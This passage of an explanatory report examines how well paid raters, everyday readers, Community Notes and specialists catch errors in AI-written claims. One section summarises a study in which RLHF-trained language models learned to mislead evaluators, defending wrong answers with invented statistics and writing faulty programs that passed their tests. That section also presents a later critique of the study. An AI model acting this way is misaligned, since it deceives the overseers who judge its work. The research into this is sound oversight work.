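| Lewis and colleagues | Under 28 seconds | Atomic claim | Reference text | Corrected claim and verdict |
| Aly and colleagues | 165 seconds | Sentence, often with several facts | Search tool for Wikipedia | Exact evidence and verdict |
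| Niwa and colleagues | About 180 seconds | Atomic claim | Up to ten web pages | Link, passage, verdict and importance |

Unlike these raters, the Factcheck-Bench annotators had to search the open web. They needed an hour and a half for a short answer. At about seven claims per answer, that is some 12 minutes per claim, although this includes splitting the answer and correcting its errors. Three minutes is therefore reasonable only when a program finds suitable pages first. Raters who have to find the pages themselves should be allowed several times as long.

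### Measuring how often raters are right

The direct way to measure a rater's accuracy is to compare the rater's verdicts with reference labels, which researchers treat as correct because somebody took more care over them. A single percentage can mislead. In the Japanese collection, 79% of the claims that the raters could decide were true. Someone who approved every one of them without reading would score 79% and catch no errors at all. For oversight, it is more useful to know the false positive rate:

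false positive rate = false claims approved ÷ all false claims

The careless rater's false positive rate is 100%.

Reference labels are usually human verdicts too, and they can be wrong. Lewis and colleagues compared their students' labels with the dialogues' original labels and found that they differed on 60 of the 227 passages (26%). In 52 of those 60, the students had found something unverifiable in a passage that the original labels accepted. Thirty-four of the 52 passages contained an unsupported or contradicted statement, and the other 18 contained opinions or expressions of uncertainty. Splitting the passages into claims may have made the students look harder, but they also had different instructions. A careful rater scored against the original labels would have been marked wrong for noticing real faults.

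Many employers test raters before hiring them. Aly and colleagues had 100 candidates judge two sets of ten claims with known verdicts, and accepted 54 of them. An entrance test shows what people can do when they know they are being watched. To measure their ordinary work, an employer can mix in hidden test claims, which have known verdicts but look like all the others.

Such a test needs plenty of false claims. Fifty claims drawn at random from the Japanese collection would include only six or seven false ones. If a rater missed one out of six, the rater's actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 60%. It makes sense to include many more false claims than raters would normally meet, though not so many that they notice. This is expensive, because 50 claims take each rater two and a half hours at three minutes per claim, and somebody has to establish the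 right verdicts beforehand.

### Agreement between raters

Checking whether raters agree is cheaper, because it requires no reference labels. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers usually report a statistic that allows for it, such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each label 90% of claims true and the rest false without reading any of them. They will agree on 82% of the claims, and kappa will be zero. If two raters who use the labels in the same proportions agree on 94%, kappa is 0.67, where one means perfect agreement.

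Aly and colleagues had two or three people judge about a tenth of their claims and obtained a kappa of 0.65. Raters disagreed mostly because of differences in their search for evidence. When they picked identical evidence, agreement on the verdict reached 0.92. In a third of the disagreements between pairs, one rater decided there was not enough information, although only 5% of all claims received that label. In other cases, raters miscounted the cells of a large table, missed a false detail in a long claim or never found the right page.

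Raters who work from the same evidence can agree and still be wrong. In the Japanese project, all three raters saw the same candidate pages, so none of them could know if the decisive page was missing. Niwa and colleagues had two other people relabel 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels matched for 94%. But these two people were given the passages that the original raters had chosen. Their agreement is good evidence that the original raters understood the passages, but it barely tests whether they chose the right ones.

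Shared instructions have a similar effect. Suppose the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer without mentioning Canada. Aly and colleagues told raters to call this claim refuted, because someone who believed it would feel misled. An older project, FEVER, required explicit evidence against a claim, so its raters would have had to answer "not enough information". The raters within each project could all agree, even though the two projects gave the same claim different labels.

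Agreement also rises when researchers discard the difficult cases. The two raters in the project by Dentan and colleagues had a kappa of 0.80 on a random sample of the original answers. The researchers then eliminated 39% of the claims by removing every answer on which two AI models had disagreed, along with a handful of technical failures. On a sample of what remained, their kappa was 0.92. Someone who oversees a deployed AI system has to deal with the ambiguous claims too, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

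If each claim has one right verdict, at least one rater is wrong whenever two raters disagree. If they disagree on 10% of claims, their error rates must add up to at least 10%, so their average error rate is at least 5%. Agreement figures can therefore set a minimum for the error rate but not a maximum, because both raters can agree on a wrong verdict.

### What a majority vote adds

Extra raters can correct one another's slips. If three raters choose between "true" and "false", each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

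P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When three raters make independent errors and each is right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. The vote is right 90% of the time if each rater is 80% accurate, but only 65% of the time if each is 60% accurate. If the raters do worse than a coin toss, the majority vote is less accurate than a single rater.

Raters' errors are rarely independent, because the same misleading page can mislead everyone. Suppose three raters are each right 90% of the time, but half of their errors fall on claims where all three make the same mistake. A majority vote then raises accuracy only to 94%. Adding more raters can't raise it above 95% unless they use different evidence. Sending one rater to search for new pages may therefore help more than asking another to read the old ones.

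Niwa and colleagues counted raters' votes on a claim only when some said "supported" and others said "refuted". If one rater found evidence for a claim and the other two answered "not enough evidence", the final label was "supported". These rules settled 98% of the labels automatically, but that figure doesn't measure agreement, since one rater could override two others.

Giving one rater so much power makes sense because failing to find a passage is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If each rater has a 70% chance of finding the decisive passage, at least one of the three will find it 97% of the time, but two or more will do so only 78% of the time. The drawback is that the Japanese rule produces more unjustified verdicts on claims the pages cannot settle. If each rater has a 5% chance of mistaking an irrelevant passage for evidence, this happens up to 14% of the time, compared with less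 than 1% under a majority vote. The rule suits projects where raters often miss evidence but seldom misread it. Quickly rechecking every verdict that rests on one rater's passage would remove much of the risk.

Where a plain three-rater majority vote is appropriate, it need not triple the cost of using one rater. When the first two raters agree on a true-or-false question, a third cannot change the result. Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time will disagree on 18% of claims, so calling in a third only for those claims requires 2.18 verdicts per claim on average instead of three. At three minutes per verdict, that is about six and a half minutes per claim instead of nine.

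### Persuasive answers and short time limits

How often raters err depends on the answers as well as on the raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how people's errors change after a language model has trained to win their approval. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to approve answers that merely sound right, the model may learn to give such answers.

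The researchers used two small language models of the time. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, with a reward model specific to this task and with a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. The other model wrote short programs, and its reward depended on whether a program passed two easy tests, which stood in for a human check.

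They then recruited 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the first model's answers. The freelancers could see the passage, had three minutes per answer, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions, from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each output.

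| Task and training | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models got hardly any more answers right. In the worst case, the evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss. They tried at least as hard as they had before the training. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models were better at defending wrong answers, for example with invented statistics, and some of their faulty programs passed every test the evaluators thought of.

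Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause of this change in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the training program had drastically shortened the reading passages. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. The first model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, since the reward model could do little more than reward it for answers that sounded correct.

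Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using complete passages, a newer language model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so the other changes must have had some effect too.

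The programming result is more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions were shortened, but in a longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They did not rerun that experiment. In a reply included in the same account, Wen and colleagues argue that shortening texts is common where computing power is limited. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read long sources. That is reasonable to study, but it makes the passage experiment a poor guide to what happens when developers give both models the full text.

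The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows how the freelancers would have judged answers from the corrected training. Their criticism concerns how the models learned to mislead and does not undermine the measurements of the freelancers' errors. Even before the disputed training, the freelancers approved between 41 and 47% of the wrong answers they saw. They averaged three minutes, but reading 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour at an ordinary pace, so they could not finish the text. Their error rate should not be applied to the Japanese raters, who also averaged three minutes but could usually settle a claim from a short passage.

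Anyone planning spot checks needs to measure raters' accuracy again when the AI system changes, especially if the new version has trained on the raters' verdicts. The hidden test claims should come from the new system's answers, because the old system's errors may be easier to spot. People without a time limit should set the reference labels.

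## What ordinary readers do when they try to check a claim

Unlike paid raters, who judge the claims an employer sends them, ordinary readers come across claims while looking something up and decide for themselves whether to check them. Readers are unpaid and far outnumber raters, so they could add a great deal to oversight even if only a few percent checked carefully and reported what they found.

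### How often readers open the sources

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025 for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The panel made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above its results. People opened a source cited in the Overview on 1% of visits to these pages. They also clicked on ordinary results less often (on 8% of visits, against 15% without an Overview) and more often stopped browsing altogether.

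The 1% figure is probably a little low, because the researchers counted only the first three cited sources, which were all Google showed without an extra click. They also collected the search pages in April, and some of the summaries and links may have changed by then. Readers who didn't click may not have needed to check anything, or may have checked another way, such as with a second search. Still, opening a cited source is about the easiest way to check a claim, and people hardly ever did it.

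The panel members also differed widely in how readily they clicked on search results. In the researchers' statistical model, a person one standard deviation more inclined to click than average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking on a result. If readers differ as much in how readily they click on cited sources, a small minority does most of the checking.

People say they check sources much more often than browsing data shows. In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a third said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do. If a third of users opened a source for one summary in four, the overall rate would be at least 8%. The survey and the browsing data cover different countries and periods, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Many people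 probably overstate how often they check because they remember the times they did or think they should have.

The published figures for chatbots are mostly self-reports. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents in 27 markets say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. But only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news at all, so the figure among users is roughly four in ten. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey by the polling company Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click on links. Pew's data do not cover chatbots, so they can't show how much people exaggerate in these surveys. If people overstate their checking of chatbots as much as they seem to for search summaries, the real rates are far lower.

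Chatbot users who click through to news sources are more likely to do so for more detail (51%) than to verify facts (44%) or check the source (43%), according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, which reports on the same 2026 survey. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot itself how reliable a source is. This takes seconds, but the assessment may share the faults of the original answer. Users are also more trusting than non-users, with 44% trusting news from chatbots compared with 17%.

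### Whether searching helps

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found in five experiments with American adults that searching online to check false news articles made people more likely to believe them.

Most of the experiments used popular articles published in the previous two or three days, from both mainstream and low-quality sites. Fact-checks rarely exist so soon, so six professional fact-checkers judged each article at the same time as the participants, and their most common verdict became the reference label. In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 3,006 people and encouraged a random half to search before judging. People called a false article true about 30% of the time without that encouragement and about 36% of the time with it.

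In the next three experiments, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The fifth compared two groups, as the first had, but it required one group to use Google and recorded the results with a browser extension.

| Experiment | Articles | Comparison | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 48 hours old | Two groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
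| 2 | Up to 48 hours old | Before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not statistically significant) |
| 3 | The same articles, 3 to 6 months later | Before and after searching | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | About COVID-19, up to 72 hours old | Before and after searching | +6.7 | +3.0 (not statistically significant) |
| 5 | Up to 72 hours old | Two groups | +10.7 | +15 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed theirs to false.

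Poor search results seem to explain much of the effect. Aslett and colleagues rated the results in the fifth experiment with scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess the reliability of news sites. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who saw results in which at least a tenth of the links were unreliable. Those who saw only highly reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched.

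People's search terms affected the results they got. When they pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches containing that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those containing "famine" without "engineered" before it did. Few reputable outlets use such a phrase, so the results come mostly from sites that repeat the story, which researchers call a data void. The evidence that unreliable results mislead people is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect of searching, because nobody assigned good or bad results at random. People with less experience of the internet were more likely to paste in the headline, and they may also have been easier to mislead.

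A reader who pastes a chatbot's sentence into a search engine could be misled in the same way, especially if the chatbot has repeated a rumour. But many AI errors are different, such as a wrong date that appears on no website. A search for the right date will bring up ordinary reference pages, and Aslett's experiments are a poor guide to what happens in that case.

Searching also increased belief in true articles, and in the two experiments that compared separate groups, this increase was larger than the increase for false articles. In the Japanese collection, 79% of the claims that raters could decide were true. If searching affected readers of those claims as it did in the fifth experiment, then out of every hundred claims they would accept about twelve more true ones and two more false ones. That might satisfy a reader looking for claims to rely on, but a reader trying to catch errors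 would catch fewer than without searching.

Later work suggests that how people search matters more than whether they search. *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 765 searches about false articles in the fifth experiment. People who recognised the article as false made more queries (1.8 on average, against 1.5) and borrowed fewer words from the headline. The researchers then had 200 people each check one new misleading article with a search engine. Of these, 59% identified it as misleading, 31% believed it and the rest could not decide. The median participant took under six minutes for the whole study, including the questionnaire. Search tips had no clear effect. Of those advised to read all the results before rewording a query, 78% got the right answer, against 60% of those given no tip, but each group had only about 40 people and the researchers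 did not test the difference.

Everyone in that study searched, so it can't confirm or refute the claim that searching raises belief. Two other studies suggest that searching does not always mislead, though they differ too much from Aslett's to count as failed replications. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching online than before. They had already doubted the videos, however, and some might have grown more sceptical simply by thinking again. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a trial with 2,666 German adults. The researchers taught some participants the fact-checkers' technique of lateral reading, and others to search for evidence on a specific claim. Both groups became slightly better at telling reliable from unreliable information, but two weeks later they were no longer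 measurably better than people who had received no training.

### Why readers leave claims unchecked

It is tempting to put the low rate of checking down to laziness or blind trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously. A simple rule captures the idea. A check is worthwhile if

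p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the claim is false, d the chance that checking would reveal this, L the loss from believing a false claim and c the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes three minutes and reveals 60% of errors. If 10% of claims are false, checking pays only when a mistake would cost the reader more than 50 minutes. If 2% are false, it has to cost more than four hours. Most questions that people put to a search engine matter far less than that. The rule also implies that readers will check less as AI systems become more accurate, so a larger share of the remaining errors will get past them.

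Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes, which let them precisely vary how much effort checking took. Participants had to find the real exit among four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Over-reliance generally means accepting an AI's verdict when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. The researchers measured it more simply and slightly more broadly, as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

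The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. When the AI gave only a suggestion, people accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which they could easily solve themselves. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, so they could spot an error if the path crossed a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers, because following a line was much less work than solving the maze.

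The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but took more effort to follow. People given these directions accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who received no explanation. In a third, exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may not be zero.

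In a fourth experiment, people solved some mazes for a bonus of one cent and others for 50 cents, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. In a fifth, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to follow or the mazes were harder.

Mazes differ from factual claims because anyone who looks closely can see a path cross a wall, while a reader who opens a source may still not know whether to believe it. The participants had also practised with the AI and seen it make mistakes. Still, the results help explain why links alone achieve so little. A link to a forty-page document is like the written directions, since both provide the evidence but leave the reader to work through it. Showing the decisive passage beside the claim would be closer to highlighting the path, provided the passage supports the claim.

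### Many readers judging together

If readers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is only slightly more accurate than a single reader, but a majority vote of 25 is right about 85% of the time and one of 101 about 98% of the time. In practice, people who share a political outlook tend to make the same mistakes, though some of these can cancel out in a crowd with equal numbers from each side. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites earlier studies in which small, politically balanced crowds were as accurate as professional fact-checkers.

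Balancing the crowd does not help when a claim misleads most people on both sides. Crowds also save time only if each member can judge quickly, or if the members are volunteers. If 25 people each spend nearly six minutes, as in the study by Elsweiler and colleagues, the total is about two and a half hours, which is within the range of a professional fact-check.

The largest volunteer system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Contributors write a short note correcting or adding context to a post, and others rate how helpful the note is. X does not simply count the ratings. Its main algorithm, which Laprevotte sets out, predicts each rating as

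rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

where μ is an overall average. The last term absorbs the support that a note gets just because its raters share its outlook. X publishes a note only if the remaining helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is not extreme and it passes several other tests.

The algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, as if each note had started with about nine neutral ratings. After allowing for the raters' generosity and viewpoint, suppose a note earns an average of r per rating from k raters. Its score is roughly

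score = r × k ÷ (k + 9)

A note whose ratings average 0.8 needs nine ratings to reach 0.40, one averaging 0.6 needs 18, and one averaging 0.5 needs 36. This keeps X from publishing a note just because a few friends liked it, but it also delays good notes until enough people have rated them.

Many notes are never published, and others appear late. Laprevotte cites earlier findings that X publishes only 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared, and that Meta, which adopted a similar system in 2025, publishes 6%. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd (2025)* reports that posts received their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours but an average of 65.7, because some notes arrived very late. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd (2025)* reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 before the note receives a verdict. About 88%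 of the health notes never collected enough ratings to receive a verdict. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that roughly 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened by the time a note appears.

X seldom publishes a bad note, but it leaves most misleading posts uncorrected. Medical professionals judged 98% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and other studies found that notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by about half.

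AI has made it harder to check claims through Community Notes. Since July 2025, contributors have been able to submit AI-written notes, while people still do the rating. *Community Notes Across Platforms (2026)* reports that the number of notes submitted rose 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that the total number of ratings grew by only about 3%, even though notes had become easier to write.

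A better rule can publish more notes from the same ratings. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. Independent raters thought these notes were about as good as the ones that X published and the new rule did not. But for notes that both methods approved, the new rule saved a median of less than an hour, because any rule has to wait for people to submit ratings.

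### What error reports can add

Community Notes works because thousands of people see the same post. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, so nobody else can write a correction or rate one. The company that runs the chatbot can collect users' error reports, but each report normally depends on one reader.

Reader reports can reveal errors that a system repeats to many people, but they will miss nearly all of those it makes only once. Suppose 1% of readers open a source, 59% of those recognise a false claim as false, and 10% of those report it. If a search summary shows the claim to 10,000 people, the company can expect about six reports. If the claim appears in a single private conversation, the chance of a report is about one in 1,700. The 10% is a guess, and the other two figures come from different settings, so only the order of magnitude matters.

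Some users' reports of mistakes are valuable because the reader didn't need to check the claim. A resident knows that the local library has closed, and an employee knows that the company never made a certain product. A paid rater might spend an hour on such a claim without finding a page that settles it. Users can also report a mistake within minutes of seeing it, while a monthly spot check might not include it.

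But the errors readers report are a poor sample of the errors a system makes. Readers will tend to notice claims that contradict what they already believe and overlook those that suit them. They will check when the stakes are high or the evidence is easy to find, so they will miss plausible errors in small details or in subjects they know little about. Some reports will also be wrong. Laprevotte cites research showing that Community Notes contributors disproportionately flag posts they disagree with. Staff therefore have to verify the reports, and checking a thousand at five minutes each would take 83 person-hours.

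A company also can't use the number of user reports to track a system's error rate. If a new version makes half as many errors and its users check half as often because they trust it more, reports will fall by three-quarters. A company relying on those reports would think errors had fallen by three-quarters too, when they had fallen by only half. Asking a random selection of users to check particular claims would remove the bias in who volunteers. But four in ten people fail to recognise a misleading article even after searching, so the company would learn more from trained raters whose accuracy it has measured.

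## Claims that take specialists a long time to check

A paid rater can check a claim in three minutes when one web page settles it and software has already found that page. Many claims in deep research reports can't be settled by a single page. Checking one can mean reading several papers and knowing the field well enough to notice what they leave out. The fullest measurements of this work are in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study in which specialists checked AI-written reports in their own fields.

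One of these reports, about drugs that prevent HIV infection, stated that the 2024 PILLAR trial had found that 75% of American participants preferred an injection to daily pills. A specialist looked up the trial in a public registry, which gave an expected completion date of December 2025, so final results could not have come out in 2024. The specialist then read the press release cited in the report, which described other groups of patients and mentioned neither PILLAR nor the 75%. Other trials had reported similar preferences, so a rater who only searched for the percentage might well have approved the claim.

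Another claim was that reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. No single source could settle this, so the specialist went through recent reviews, found few direct comparisons with rival methods, and marked the claim inconclusive.

According to Huang and colleagues, one difficult claim can take hours to check, and a report can contain hundreds of claims. A pilot also suggested that a specialist's competence is very narrow. People with PhD-level knowledge of one branch of language-model research were often slower and less accurate at checking a report on a neighbouring branch. A second opinion added little, because a checker from slightly outside the subject tended to defer to the first checker. These are the researchers' impressions, and they published no figures from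 the pilot.

### Specialists working alone

For the main study, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each wrote six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Three AI systems wrote reports on these questions, and each specialist picked the one report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies that only about five specialists took part.

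The researchers chose about 40 sentences per report to be checked. They favoured sentences that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as possibly false, so the sample was harder than a random one. A sentence counted as unsupported if any detail in it was unsupported.

Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 were hidden test claims. Twenty-three were true, and for these the researchers chose narrow statements with a citation and confirmed that the cited source supported them. They made the other 120 by altering real sentences from the reports, imitating mistakes that AI systems had made in the pilot. Three examples show the kinds of change:

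- A report credited one paper with a finding about mobile genes and another with a finding about how long resistance genes persist in soil. The altered sentence swapped the two papers.
- A report put antibiotic resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells. The altered sentence gave one in 300.
- A study of people learning languages on Duolingo found that perseverance was among the factors associated with better listening scores. The altered sentence called it the primary factor.

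The researchers produced hidden test claims by altering sentences. They only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which takes far less work than investigating a claim from scratch.

Working alone, the specialists correctly judged 87 of the 143 hidden test claims (60.8%). They knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them, and they reported high confidence in their verdicts. About a month after the study, the researchers showed the specialists the test claims and how they had been made. The specialists then agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts, so disagreement over the correct answers can't explain the low score.

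As with the paid raters, the score depends on the mix of true and false claims, and rejecting every hidden test claim unread would have scored 84%. The paper does not give separate scores for true and altered claims, but the total score limits what they could be. The specialists approved 56 of the 120 altered claims if they judged all 23 true ones correctly, and 33 if they got all 23 wrong, so their false positive rate was between 28% and 47%. It was probably near the top of that range, since the true claims were narrow and came with a citation.

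A specialist with that false positive rate could still be right most of the time on ordinary output. Without the altered sentences, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. On that mix, a specialist who approved 47% of the unsupported claims and rejected none of the supported ones would be right 87% of the time. That is much higher than 60.8%, but the specialist would still report an error rate of 14% when the real one was 27%.

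Altered sentences may also be easier or harder to catch than the errors AI systems make by themselves. A changed number can contradict the next paragraph of the report, which makes it easier to notice. But two of the three alterations above, as printed, also removed the link to the source, so a specialist would have had to find the study first. With only about five specialists, one careless or unusually careful person could also have changed the result substantially.

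### Judging evidence that a machine has found

The specialists did much better when they judged an automatic checker's evidence instead of checking claims from scratch. Huang and colleagues call this procedure "Audit-then-Score". The specialists' verdicts are the first reference labels. An automatic checker then investigates every claim, and wherever its verdict differs from the current label, it submits that verdict with its evidence and reasoning. A specialist compares the two cases and accepts the new verdict only if its evidence is stronger. The next round starts from the revised labels and uses a better checker.

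The researchers ran three audit rounds. The first used a general-purpose research agent, and the other two used DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, built first on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then on GPT-5. Accuracy on the hidden test claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the last round, 13 of the 143 verdicts were still wrong, so the false positive rate was at most 11%.

Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of what happened to the hidden test claims, and its totals match the first audit round. Converted into numbers of claims, it looks like this:

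| Specialist alone | Automatic checker | Claims | Specialist's verdict after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | All right |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 right, 4 wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 right, 8 wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | All wrong |

The checker alone was right on 104 claims, or 73%, so the specialist and the checker together did better than either alone. Over-reliance was fairly rare. In the 23 cases where the specialist had been right and the checker was wrong, the specialist deferred to the checker 4 times. The researchers had told the specialists that both the checker's verdicts and their own contained mistakes, which may have kept them alert.

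The last row of the table shows the procedure's main weakness. Specialists reconsider a claim only when the checker disputes its label, so a mistake made by both goes uncorrected. A later checker may find the mistake, but only if it does not share the earlier checker's blind spot.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the machine's evidence. By the end, the specialists had worked on the same reports for four rounds and had become familiar with the subject and the sources. No comparison group spent the extra time rechecking claims without a checker's help. The first-round results suggest that the evidence helped, since specialists moved to the right answer far more often than to the wrong one, but they might have caught some of these errors just by looking again.

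Specialists can skip some disputes with little loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues used the recorded decisions to simulate specialists settling only a random share of the disputes in each round. After three rounds, accuracy reached 76.2% when they settled a quarter of the disputes, 85.3% with half, 89.5% with three-quarters and 90.9% with all of them. In another test, the researchers replaced the specialists with AI auditors. An auditor that compared its own verdict with another checker's was more accurate than that checker alone, whichever was stronger.

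### Minutes and dollars per claim

The whole project took over 400 expert-hours, including the work of the researchers' own annotators on 323 further claims from computer science reports. That makes 944 claims in all:

400 hours × 60 ÷ 944 claims = 25 minutes per claim

This is a rough estimate of the specialist time per claim for all four rounds together. It assumes that the 400 hours cover both sets of claims and little besides checking them. The estimate could be too low because the reported total is "over 400" hours, or too high if some of those hours went into writing questions or training annotators. If nearly all the hours had gone into the 621 claims of the test set, the figure would be 39 minutes per claim.

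Huang and colleagues also report how much of the specialists' time on the test set went to each round. If the claims in that set took the average 25 minutes each, these figures give an estimate of the time per claim in each round.

| Round | Claims needing specialist work | Share of specialist time | Estimated minutes per claim handled | Hidden test claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
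| Unaided | 621 | 65.5% | 17 | 60.8% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 9 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 5 | 85.3% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 5 | 90.9% |

The unaided round took about two-thirds of the time and gave the least accurate labels. In that round, the specialists spent 17 minutes per claim, nearly six times as long as the Japanese raters needed. At that rate, one specialist would take about 57 hours to check a report with 200 such claims, though the claims the researchers left out of their sample were probably easier. Spending longer on each claim might have made the specialists more accurate, but the study did not test this.

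Judging by the table, the specialists could also have skipped most of the unaided search if an automatic checker had supplied evidence from the start, but the researchers did not try this. Without first forming an independent opinion, the specialists would not have developed the habit of disagreeing with the machine, so a planner should test this approach with hidden test claims before relying on it.

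The specialists earned about 30 dollars an hour on average, so 25 minutes of their time cost roughly 13 dollars. DeepFact-Eval, an automated checker, costs 1.16 dollars per claim when built on GPT-4.1. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, and looks in each one for the details that decide the claim. It agreed with the final reference labels on 83.4% of the test set, or 87.2% when built on GPT-5. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to 21 cents per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. These models are well behind the current ones, so a checker built the same way today would probably do better.

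Older automatic checkers, which compare short claims with excerpts from search results, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. About 60% of the claims in the test set were supported, so approving every claim would have scored slightly higher. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) also found only modest agreement between such tools and experts on scientific claims. The study's annotators also disagreed about which scientific statements were worth checking, so even a simple count of errors would vary between experts.

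The reference labels behind DeepFact-Eval's 83.4% came partly from DeepFact-Eval itself, because specialists had revised them after reading its evidence in the second and third audits. This gives it an advantage over checkers that had no part in making the labels. Its published precision and recall also imply that it approved between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported claims. In one case it found the right paper and confirmed that an AI system had been tested on several sets of questions but, unlike the specialist, did not notice that the claim described one of the sets wrongly.

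The researchers also tried the checker on ExpertQA, an older collection of AI answers that specialists had labelled. The checker disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Fourteen of those disputes concerned sentences that nobody could verify, such as a suggestion to narrow down a question. Experts who did not know either verdict then rechecked 30 of the others, using search engines and AI tools, and agreed with the checker on 28. The original specialists had left no evidence for their verdicts, so some of these disputes may never have a clear answer. Asking each specialist for a link and a sentence of reasoning takes a minute or two and makes it possible to correct the label later.

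### Half an hour with a search engine

Specialists are scarce, so it would help if skilled people from other fields could check claims in their place. GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues released in 2023, gives an idea of how well such people do. Its 448 multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be "Google-proof", meaning that outsiders should not be able to find the answers with a search engine.

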